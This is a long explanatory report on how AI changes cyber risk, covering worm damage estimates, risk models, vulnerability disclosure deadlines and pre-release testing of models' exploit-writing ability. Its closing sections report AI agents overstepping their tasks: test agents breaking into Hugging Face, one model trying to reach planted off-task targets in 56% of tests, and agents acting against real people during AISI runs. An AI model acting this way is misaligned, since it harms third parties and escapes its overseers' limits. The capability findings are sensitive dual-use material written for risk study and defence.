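The evidence on WannaCry is even weaker. England's National Health Service was one of its best-documented victims, yet one study put the cost there at £5.9 million and the British health department put it at £92 million. The lower figure covers only hospitals and specialist care, which explains part of the gap. A forecast of worldwide damage can hardly be more exact than these estimates, which were made after the attack and cover only one organisation.

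NotPetya infected about 670,000 computers, far fewer than the 2004 estimate assumed for its worm, but it cost about $17,000 per computer. That figure includes losses to other companies, which the 2004 estimate did not cover. Even so, the comparison shows that an estimate can reach a plausible total from inputs that are far off.

Both worms could have done more damage. WannaCry contained a kill switch, a check for a particular web address, and a researcher stopped most of the damage after seven hours by registering that address. Until then the number of infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. Halstead and Righetti calculate that if it had kept doubling and costs had risen in proportion, the damage would have reached $6 billion after two more hours, $66 billion after six and $674 billion after ten. They do not believe the largest figures, because defenders would have disconnected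 their machines and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. The insurer Lloyd's estimated damage of $85 billion to $193 billion across three scenarios for a similar worm. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst case in 2017 would have cost around $100 billion, and note that better defences have since made such a worm harder to build.

### Nine attacks and nine experts

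SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has made the most detailed attempt to fill in the formula for AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attempt. They object to the usual practice of treating an AI model's score on capability tests as the risk, because a score is only a proxy for harm.

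A risk model can split an attack into steps, such as getting in, running code and moving to other machines, and estimate the chance of success at each. An attack fails if any step fails, so the model multiplies the chances. For example, if three steps have chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, the overall chance is 10%. If AI raises the middle step to 80%, the overall chance doubles to 20%. If AI helps only with a step that attackers already manage nearly every time, the overall chance barely changes.

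No data connect an AI model's test results with the number of attackers in the world, so Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity specialists for estimates. They approached 43, and nine agreed. The nine considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each input, they were told which hacking exercises an AI model could solve, and they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. A full set was about 50 estimates per person.

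The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about chances of success. This may be partly because a quantity, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. They disagreed more about quantities as the exercises got harder. One specialist gave an answer that was a third of the figure for a world without useful AI, perhaps after overlooking that figure. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

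For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the model with human experts, its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times the model's.

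Attackers' use of the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and leaving out the small chance of a very large loss lowers the average. So the apparent fall in risk came partly from how the AI model set its ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and suggest estimating extreme losses separately in future.

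Their model also doesn't account for how attackers and defenders react to each other. A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about the work, objected that a very profitable attack would draw many more attackers, while heavy losses would make victims improve their defences. Krys, who worked on the model, agreed that this was "probably the biggest drawback for now". The reader had also asked whether experts could estimate the annual damage just as accurately from a description of an AI model. Krys doubted that such direct estimates would be better.

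### Asking about the parts and about the whole

Halstead and Righetti applied both methods to one danger, worms that destroy or encrypt data. They argue that the hardest part of building such a worm is writing an "elite exploit", which must take control of a computer over a network without any action by the victim, gain high privileges, and work on more than ten million systems. They then asked what would happen if an open-weight AI model without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write such an exploit within three months.

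The model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members could build a worm by the chance that at least one of them would release it. It then combines the results into the chance of at least one attack. For example, if two classes had chances of 10% and 20%, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The model multiplies the combined chance by the damage to get the expected loss, then subtracts the expected loss without the new AI to find how much the AI adds.

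The inputs came from the two researchers, from cybersecurity experts and from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. For teams of about ten experienced hackers, a class that includes criminal gangs and some terrorist groups, the answers without any further progress in AI were far apart:

| Source | Could write the exploit | Could do the rest | Would release the worm | All three multiplied |
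|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Median expert | 1% | 5% | 60% | 0.03% |
| Median superforecaster | 25% | 50% | 90% | 11% |

For a worm that does $10 billion of damage, the figures in the last column give an expected loss of about $8 million, $3 million or $1.1 billion a year from this class alone. Only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered these questions, so one more reply could have changed a median a lot.

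The totals for all five classes were much closer together, usually within a factor of ten across the three sources. The model's estimate of the increase from the new AI was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. But the sources differed on which attackers would do the damage, so a measure aimed at criminal gangs might prevent most of the loss or hardly any of it.

Asking experts and superforecasters directly for damage estimates gave much larger sums. The median expert expected worms to do $15 billion of damage in 2026 without the new AI and $67 billion with it, while the median superforecaster expected $10 billion and $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the figures without the new AI implausible, since damage averaged around $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2025. The ratios are more consistent, as both groups thought the new capability would make a worm causing at least $10 billion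 of damage about three times as likely.

Some of the inputs are already out of date. In July and August 2025, the median respondent expected AI to reach this level in about 2030 or later. Mythos appeared in April 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now call those forecasts conservative.

A research team could not copy either set of results directly. SaferAI's baseline is a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, whereas the team has to compare its program with the AI tools that attackers already use. Both models also leave out the last step of the calculation, because Murray and colleagues do not model how defenders respond, and Halstead and Righetti's formula assumes that defenders gain nothing from the new AI. Halstead and Righetti discuss that gain separately and expect it to come later than the gain to attackers. Attackers could benefit within weeks, while users are still installing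 patches, but software that developers have checked with AI might take six to twelve months to replace what people run now. An estimate that covers only the first three months would therefore miss much of the benefit to defenders.

### Are such numbers falsely precise?

A figure such as $15 million looks like a measurement even when every input is a guess. Halstead and Righetti accept that people may give numbers too much weight, and that a single number can mislead when experts disagree deeply. Someone who wants a particular answer can also get it by adjusting the least certain input, and readers may not notice.

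Supporters of numerical estimates reply that unaided judgement is also biased, and is harder to check. Two reviewers can agree that a risk is "significant" while one means a million dollars and the other a billion. Once they write down the inputs to their estimates, they can see where they differ. A numerical forecast, such as a tenfold rise in damage, can also be checked later against loss records.

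The figures for criminal gangs support this reply. Halstead and Righetti and the experts arrived at similar products for different reasons. The two researchers thought that gangs would rarely release a worm because it would attract the police, while the experts thought that gangs would be willing but could not build one. Better evidence on how gangs have behaved would help settle whether they are willing, and tests of AI models would help show whether they could build a worm. Researchers can use this comparison to decide what to study next, but $1.1 billion a year is still not a reliable forecast.

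Even a good estimate doesn't determine how much expected damage is too much. Halstead and Righetti point out that California's law on advanced AI uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose setting such limits with Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities so that new evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. SaferAI's model also uses a Bayesian network. These networks can update estimates consistently, but people still have to choose the limit.

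For the invented team, the calculation is most useful for deciding what to test. The rare disaster accounts for most of the $15 million, so whether the program could help start a worm matters more than whether 200 or 300 criminals would use it. The file that attacks the image application is a poor starting point for a worm, because every victim would have to open it and email filters now stop most malicious attachments. But the program also works on other patches, including those for services that accept connections directly from the internet. The team would need to try the program on some of those patches before setting the chance of a disaster close to zero.

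## When do security researchers publish a flaw, and does the timing still work?

The losses in the invented team's calculation depend partly on when it publishes, because an exploit does the most harm while few users have installed the fix. Security researchers and software vendors have argued about this timing for decades. Happe and colleagues write that practitioners favoured full disclosure because they thought defenders had to know about attacks, while vendors and public response centres preferred coordinated disclosure.

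Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue that publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it helps users little and may help attackers a lot. They think the vendor should choose the date, since it knows how long a sound repair takes. Google's researchers followed this practice for over a decade. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

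A vendor has less reason to patch a flaw quickly when its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, treats the publication date as a way to influence vendors. In its economic model, a public body decides how long a flaw stays secret, and the vendor decides when to release the patch.

Slow repairs matter more when attackers also know of the flaw, and Project Zero has growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same flaws it does. It therefore set a deadline, after which it publishes the flaw even if the vendor has not finished the repair.

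### Google's 90 days plus 30

Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the report to make a patch available. If it meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, which gives users time to install the patch. If it misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes on day 90. A vendor that will be slightly late can ask for up to 14 extra days, but the details still come out on day 120, so its users get less time to install the patch.

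If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. Secrecy protects users less in that case, and people who know about an attack can sometimes defend themselves before a patch exists.

| Situation | Vendor's patch | Details become public |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | Day 47 | Day 77 |
| Ordinary flaw | Day 83 | Day 113 |
| Ordinary flaw, extra time granted | Day 100 | Day 120 |
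| Ordinary flaw, no extra time | None by day 90 | Day 90 |
| Flaw under attack | Day 5 | Day 35 |
| Flaw under attack, three extra days granted | Day 9 | Day 37 |
| Flaw under attack, no extra time | None by day 7 | Day 7 |

Project Zero added the 14-day grace period in 2015, after it had published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). In 2020 it tried publishing on day 90 even if the patch arrived earlier, so users had 80 days to update if the vendor took ten days to release a patch, but only one day if it took 89. Willis (2021) announced the change to 90 plus 30 days and said the extra 30 days were for users to install the patch.

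Vendors usually meet the deadline set by Google's Project Zero. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within an extra 14 days. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. Google has extended the deadline in only ten cases in the team's history. One was Spectre and Meltdown, a group of design flaws in computer processors, which took 216 days.

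Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures suggest that deadlines work, but they include no comparison group of vendors without deadlines, and the industry may have become faster for other reasons. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fix its reports first and delay those without deadlines, so some of the apparent gain may be a change in the order of repairs.

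The policy's critics worry most about the 60 unpatched flaws. Project Zero replies that each report usually covers only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another flaw to use. This argument depends on the rest of the attack being hard to build. Project Zero defends publishing proof-of-concept code on the same grounds, and adds that defenders use the code to test fixes and detect attacks.

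### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Some patches reach users only after another company passes them on. The maker of a graphics chip may fix its driver, for example, but phone companies must then add the fix to their own updates. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. Willis (2025) hoped that phone companies and others would then know to ask for the fix, and argued that so little information would not help attackers. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

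Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, shows that the team was still using the 90-day deadline in November 2026. Repair times varied widely. The maintainers of FreeType, an open-source program for drawing fonts, fixed each of four flaws within four days, while the chip designer Imagination took 84 to 101 days. Six reports from 2026 were overdue, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. For most of the fixed flaws, the list gives "unknown" as the date the fix first reached a user's device.

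Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting in products with digital elements. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available.

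The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. Organisations that support open-source software do not have to file these reports until December 2027, as Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

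This duty applies to manufacturers, who report to authorities, and does not set when researchers publish. A laboratory demonstration does not count as exploitation by attackers. But if the invented team published its program and criminals used it against the image application, the application's maker would have a day to warn the authorities.

A central collection of these reports would also help attackers, because it would list flaws that they can exploit and that may have no fix. An independent guide to the law, cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), explains that a national team may delay sharing a report if the contents are too sensitive, if it cannot guarantee confidentiality, or if the reporting system is compromised or down. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation 2026/881* (2026) also allows a delay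 while the national team mediates a coordinated disclosure, until the parties consent to release.

### Does publication lead to more attacks?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang point out in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* that the choice between these policies depends on how attackers respond to disclosure and to patches. They found that public, patched flaws attracted more attacks, on average, than secret or unpatched ones. Attackers may have learned about the flaws from the patches. But vendors may also have been quicker to patch the flaws that attackers wanted most, in which case the patches did not cause the difference.

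Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders had published in full with flaws they had disclosed in a limited way. They used alerts from attack detectors that a security company ran for its clients in 2006 and 2007, and matched them with the US national database of vulnerabilities. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target systems, but the total number of attacks did not change. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), the same researchers add that attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended sooner.

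An earlier attack is worse for users who have not updated, even if the total number of attacks stays the same. Full disclosure also had a greater effect when many other flaws became public at the same time, perhaps because defenders were busy. This may matter more now that AI is increasing the number of reported flaws.

Paying finders to disclose flaws privately seems to reduce attacks. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, examined two years of security alerts and found that flaws disclosed through markets that pay finders had a lower risk of exploitation and fewer exploitation attempts. But the study did not assign flaws to a method of disclosure at random. The flaws that finders sell may differ from those they post online, and statistical adjustments can remove only the differences that researchers have measured.

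The largest body of data on exploit code comes from a series of reports by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, using records from the security company Kenna. In the first volume, *Prioritization to Prediction*, attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code existed, and detected attacks rose fivefold when the code came out. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and repair records from nearly 500 organisations:

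| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Timing of attacks when code preceded the patch | 98 days earlier on average |
| Average repair time in the first year | 63 days if code came first, 53 if the patch came first |
| Attacks on exploited flaws with public code | Nearly 15 times as many as on those without |
| Organisations reporting attacks on those flaws | Six times as many |

The repair times are evidence against the claim that early exploit code makes defenders act faster. Tools for detecting the attacks also arrived later when code preceded the patch. Cyentia concluded that publishing code early harms defenders, and said it had ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks. That is too strong, because Cyentia could only compare different flaws, not the same flaw with and without public code. People may write exploits mainly for flaws that attackers already favour, so some of the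 15-fold difference would probably exist even if nobody published code.

The evidence that disclosure speeds up patches has a similar weakness. Arora and colleagues collected data on how quickly vendors fixed flaws from 2001 to 2003. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted how long those flaws remained unfixed and did not find that vendors fixed publicly disclosed ones sooner. The comparison could miss a real effect of disclosure, because finders may report the most serious flaws privately and vendors may fix those first.

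In *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6*, Cyentia measured how quickly organisations install patches, using 473 flaws published in 2019 that attackers had exploited. Organisations generally took a month after a patch's release to fix half of their affected machines. By Cyentia's measure, attackers were ahead for nine of the 15 months it studied, or 12 if exploit code came out before the patch. Volume 7 used more data and measured from a flaw's publication, and by that measure defenders were ahead throughout.

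Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software. A waiting period that suits an automatically updated browser may therefore be far too short for a company's accounting software.

### Anthropic's test on 39 patches

All of these data come from a time when few people could turn a patch into an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how far AI had changed this. They worked at Anthropic, and their strongest model was the company's Claude Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected organisations under the Project Glasswing programme.

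The researchers tested the model on 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Firefox's source code is public, but the model had to work out the Windows changes from compiled programs. In both tests, it had a command line and a text editor but no internet access.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
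| What the model received | The change to the source code, the component's name, the severity rating, and test versions from before and after the patch | Compiled versions from before and after, public debugging information, a partial reconstruction of the code, a list of changes and Microsoft's advisory |
| What counted as a proof of concept | It crashed the old version but not the new one | It crashed the old system when an ordinary user ran it |
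| What counted as an exploit | It read a random secret from a file that should have been out of reach, on the old version only | It gave an ordinary user full control of the system |
| Proofs of concept | 14 of 18, in about three hours | 18 of 21, within six hours, for about $2,200 |
| Working exploits | 8, in roughly 12 hours | 8, for $15,700 |

The graders guarded against false successes. For Windows, they rebuilt each submission and ran it on a fresh machine, and an AI model checked that the submission used the intended flaw and had not tampered with the test. For Firefox, the researchers removed the maintainers' test from the patch because it might have shown the model being tested how to trigger the flaw.

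Mythos wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. If it had started when the fix appeared in the public source code, it would have finished 18 days before Mozilla released the corrected browser. Working Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each on average. The reported times exclude the roughly two hours that other software took to prepare files the researchers gave the model.

With their safeguards off, Anthropic's publicly available models also did well at triggering flaws but were much worse at using them to take control. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the Firefox flaws and turned two into exploits. It triggered 15 of the Windows flaws and exploited none. Mythos was also more reliable. When the researchers gave it and two other models 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, Mythos produced a proof of concept every time for seven flaws, while the other two did so for one each.

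### Microsoft's ratings

Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos triggered 13 of those 14 and used one rated "Exploitation Unlikely" to take full control of the system.

The model triggered five of the other seven flaws, so the lower ratings did not identify flaws that were harder for it to trigger. But most of these successes were crashes, and Microsoft was forecasting what attackers would do. Attackers may ignore a flaw they could exploit because an easier one is available. The 13 forecasts could therefore still be right, but the result shows that a low rating is weak evidence that an attack would be difficult.

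The security company Rapid7 has proposed that systems for ranking flaws should account for exploits that AI has demonstrably produced. It notes that EPSS forecasts are based on past attacks, so they may underestimate what attackers with AI can do. Such an exploit would be useful additional evidence, but an organisation should still check whether attackers can reach the flaw in its own network.

### What a real attacker would still have to do

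Xiao and colleagues note that attackers with a working exploit must still find targets, deliver it and avoid detection. Their Firefox tests used the code-running component on its own, so they did not show that an attacker could control a victim's computer through the full browser. The Windows exploits all required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine. A criminal could get that access with a stolen password or another flaw, but the tests did not include that step.

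The comparison with human attackers is also imprecise. Xiao and colleagues point out that WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Criminals may spend part of that time choosing victims or waiting for a good moment, so these figures don't measure how long people need to write an exploit. The experiment had no comparison group of human experts working on the same patches.

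Xiao and colleagues conclude that a person without specialised knowledge could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. The costs make this plausible for someone with access to an unrestricted model. But the researchers built the test system themselves, chose types of flaw that it could grade automatically, and did not ask beginners to try it. The results are solid evidence of what Mythos could do with a well-designed setup, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do in June 2026.

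### When withholding the exploit still helps

These results reduce what the invented team gains by holding back an exploit for the image application. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half of the users without the patch install it every seven days. If attackers need 30 days to write the exploit by hand, about 5% of users are still unprotected when it is ready, compared with about 95% if an AI model writes it in 12 hours.

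If attackers can make their own exploit from the patch in half a day, withholding the team's exploit cannot protect those users, but faster updates can. If every machine were a target as soon as an exploit existed, the average user would be exposed for almost ten days under the seven-day pattern, but only about one day if half of the remaining users updated every day.

Some real updates are slower. Xiao and colleagues report that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service for managing updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and does not force a restart until day 11. Medical devices and industrial equipment may have to wait for scheduled maintenance. Advice on disconnecting a device or turning off a feature may help their users more than keeping the flaw secret for another month.

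Withholding exploit code can still help when no patch exists, because attackers have no fix to study. It can also help when the available models fail to exploit a flaw. Even Mythos produced no working exploit for ten of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows patches, so publishing working code for those would have given its users exploits the model had not produced. People without access to such a model would benefit from published code for a wider range of flaws.

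Before deciding whether to delay publishing exploit code, the team can test whether the delay would help. It could give a current AI model the public patch, without the team's own notes, and see how long the model takes to produce a working exploit. If several attempts succeed within hours at low cost, withholding the code for another month would achieve little. If the attempts repeatedly fail, the team would have a better reason to delay, though it would have to repeat the test as new models appeared.

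### Shorter deadlines or more time to repair?

In spring 2026, some security experts argued that the 90-day deadline had become obsolete, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*. One argument for a shorter period is that several people may now find the same flaw within days of each other. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw named Dirty Frag, whose finder had agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days. Other people independently found and published the same type of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

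That case shows that even five days can be too long to keep a secret, but not that a shorter deadline would have produced a patch in time. A deadline gives a vendor a reason to hurry, which doesn't help if the vendor is already working as fast as it can. For some flaws, it may be better to agree to keep the normal deadline but publish defensive advice immediately if the secret leaks.

Cyentia, by contrast, recommends a longer interval between the patch and the release of exploit code because organisations take so long to update, and it praised Project Zero's extra 30 days for this reason. The recommendation still makes sense for code that is hard to reproduce, but the added time helps much less when AI can exploit the flaw directly from the patch. Project Zero has long regarded a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure.

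Other proposals focus on repair. In May, Doyle (2026) reported in *US weighs slashing vulnerability patching deadlines as AI-driven threats accelerate* that US officials were considering much shorter deadlines for government agencies to fix flaws that attackers are exploiting. An article that Schneier shared in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automatic repair. Xiao and colleagues also propose reducing the number of flaws by rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

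Faster patching also has risks, because a rushed update can break a working system or leave part of the flaw in place. Project Zero says that some first patches have introduced new vulnerabilities. Vendors can limit these risks by sending an update to a small group first, but each day of that trial gives attackers more time to study the patch, so a hospital and a browser maker may reasonably choose different speeds.

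### More reports than maintainers can handle

AI also makes flaws easier to find, but people still have to check most reports and approve the repairs. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that Mandiant's AI system found more than 100 genuine critical flaws in two days while the firm was responding to one incident. A large company might assign dozens of engineers to handle that many flaws, but many widely used open-source programs have only a few maintainers.

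For example, a project that can repair five flaws a week but receives eight will have a backlog of 39 after 13 weeks, which is about as long as Project Zero's 90-day deadline. If every finder publishes on day 90, users will be exposed to flaws that the maintainers had no time to fix. Extending all the deadlines would not solve the problem, because the backlog would keep growing by three flaws a week.

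Finders can reduce the work of fixing a flaw by sending a patch with each report. In a discussion among open-source maintainers (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*), Stanley (2026) agreed with another participant that anyone who goes public with a flaw should use their AI to include a possible patch. Maintainers still have to review that patch, and reviewing a bad one could take longer than writing their own. Project Zero often suggests patches, and its researchers help check that the final version works.

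The finder also controls how fast the reports arrive. If the invented team's program found 60 unknown flaws in a volunteer project's software, sending all 60 on one day would start 60 deadlines at once. The team could remove duplicates, test its suggested repairs and send the most dangerous flaws first, then agree on dates for the others. Holding back the less serious reports carries some risk, because another group's AI may find the same flaws in the meantime.

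## How is an AI model's ability to attack tested before release?

What AI models can do partly determines how many reports a volunteer project receives and how soon attackers exploit the reported flaws. Developers and government institutes test these abilities before a model's release, using tasks that range from puzzles written for students to attacks on real browsers. The more realistic tests give better evidence about misuse, but they cost more, and a few have caused harm.

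### From puzzles to working exploits

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the tester hides a secret text, the flag, in a vulnerable program or website, and the model succeeds if it submits that text. Software can grade the result, and each puzzle tests one skill, such as breaking a badly designed cipher. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, covers several sets of these puzzles, including 40 from professional-level contests. A good score shows that the model knows the techniques, but it is weak evidence that the model could carry out a whole attack, because every puzzle is guaranteed to have a weakness to find, while a real intruder has to link many steps across several machines.

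Other tests use flaws from real software. CyberGym, for instance, describes 1,507 old vulnerabilities, and for each one the model must write an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the patched version does not crash on the same input. A success is a proof of concept, like the invented team's crash of the image application, but not yet an exploit.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley designed ExploitBench to measure what a model can do beyond crashing a program. Brumley was the first author of the 2008 experiment that started the dispute over what counts as an exploit. ExploitBench largely avoids that dispute by grading 16 separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic report in *Measuring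 LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale for 21 of these flaws. The only other model to reach it did so for two, with a proprietary harness. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that the British and American governments' testing institutes have since used ExploitBench.

ExploitGym tests models on almost 900 flaws, including some in the core of Linux. In the standard setup, the model has two hours per flaw and the usual protections are off. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took control in 157 cases through the intended flaw, and in 226 when successes through other flaws are included. The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 15 and 36. The lower figure for each model measures skill at exploiting a given flaw, but an attacker would accept any flaw that worked.

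Anthropic's SCONE-bench measures how much money a model can steal in a simulation by finding and exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. On 12 contracts that real thieves exploited in 2026, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. A dollar total seems closer to actual damage than a percentage does, but with only 12 contracts, one or two valuable ones can largely determine the total.

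None of these tests requires the model to choose a victim, get into a guarded network or stay hidden there.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers run attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, with four sections and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

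AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

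The Last Ones was an easy target in some ways. AISI had already given the model access to the network, which a real intruder must first obtain. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, and drew no conclusion about whether it could attack well-defended ones.

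Failures also need careful reading. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result did not show whether it could attack the equipment.

AISI soon repeated the tests on a newer version of the model, and has since built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The main results come from its reports AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

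| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The contrast on the Zero Energy range is much clearer. That range has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in, so the two Astra models had to find their own. AISI tested them with their safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer would get.

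Safeguards matter much less for open-weight models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's best model of June 2026 on three new ranges. Kimi's parameters became public in November. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

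### Attacks on real software

The security company Irregular tests models on current software and devices, without planting a flaw or knowing whether a way in exists. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be, but these labels do not predict the models' results well. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top group, "Elite".

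OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's own experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It bypassed the operating system's restrictions on an ordinary user within 12 hours. All these attacks used previously unknown flaws. These results are stronger evidence of Astra's ability to attack than any puzzle score, though they come from only two products.

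During tests like these, models can attack systems outside the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking the ExploitGym test at the time. OpenAI later placed tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none.

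In a few of AISI's own test runs, agents acted against real people. AISI had given them internet access because real attackers have it. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring the runs live, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A small research team that wants a realistic test of its own attack agent faces the same problem with far fewer staff.

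### People with and without the model

All the tests so far leave out the person who would misuse the model. Measuring uplift (s1 − s0 in the damage formula) requires a trial in which only some of the people use the model, like the one the invented team would need.

Suppose 9 of 20 beginners succeed with the model and 4 of 20 without it. The measured uplift is 25 percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could be anywhere from nothing to more than 50 points. A useful trial therefore needs many people, and a new model may appear before the trial ends. Volunteers may also be less persistent than criminals who expect to be paid. Even so, only a trial, of these methods, directly measures how much the model helps a particular kind of attacker.

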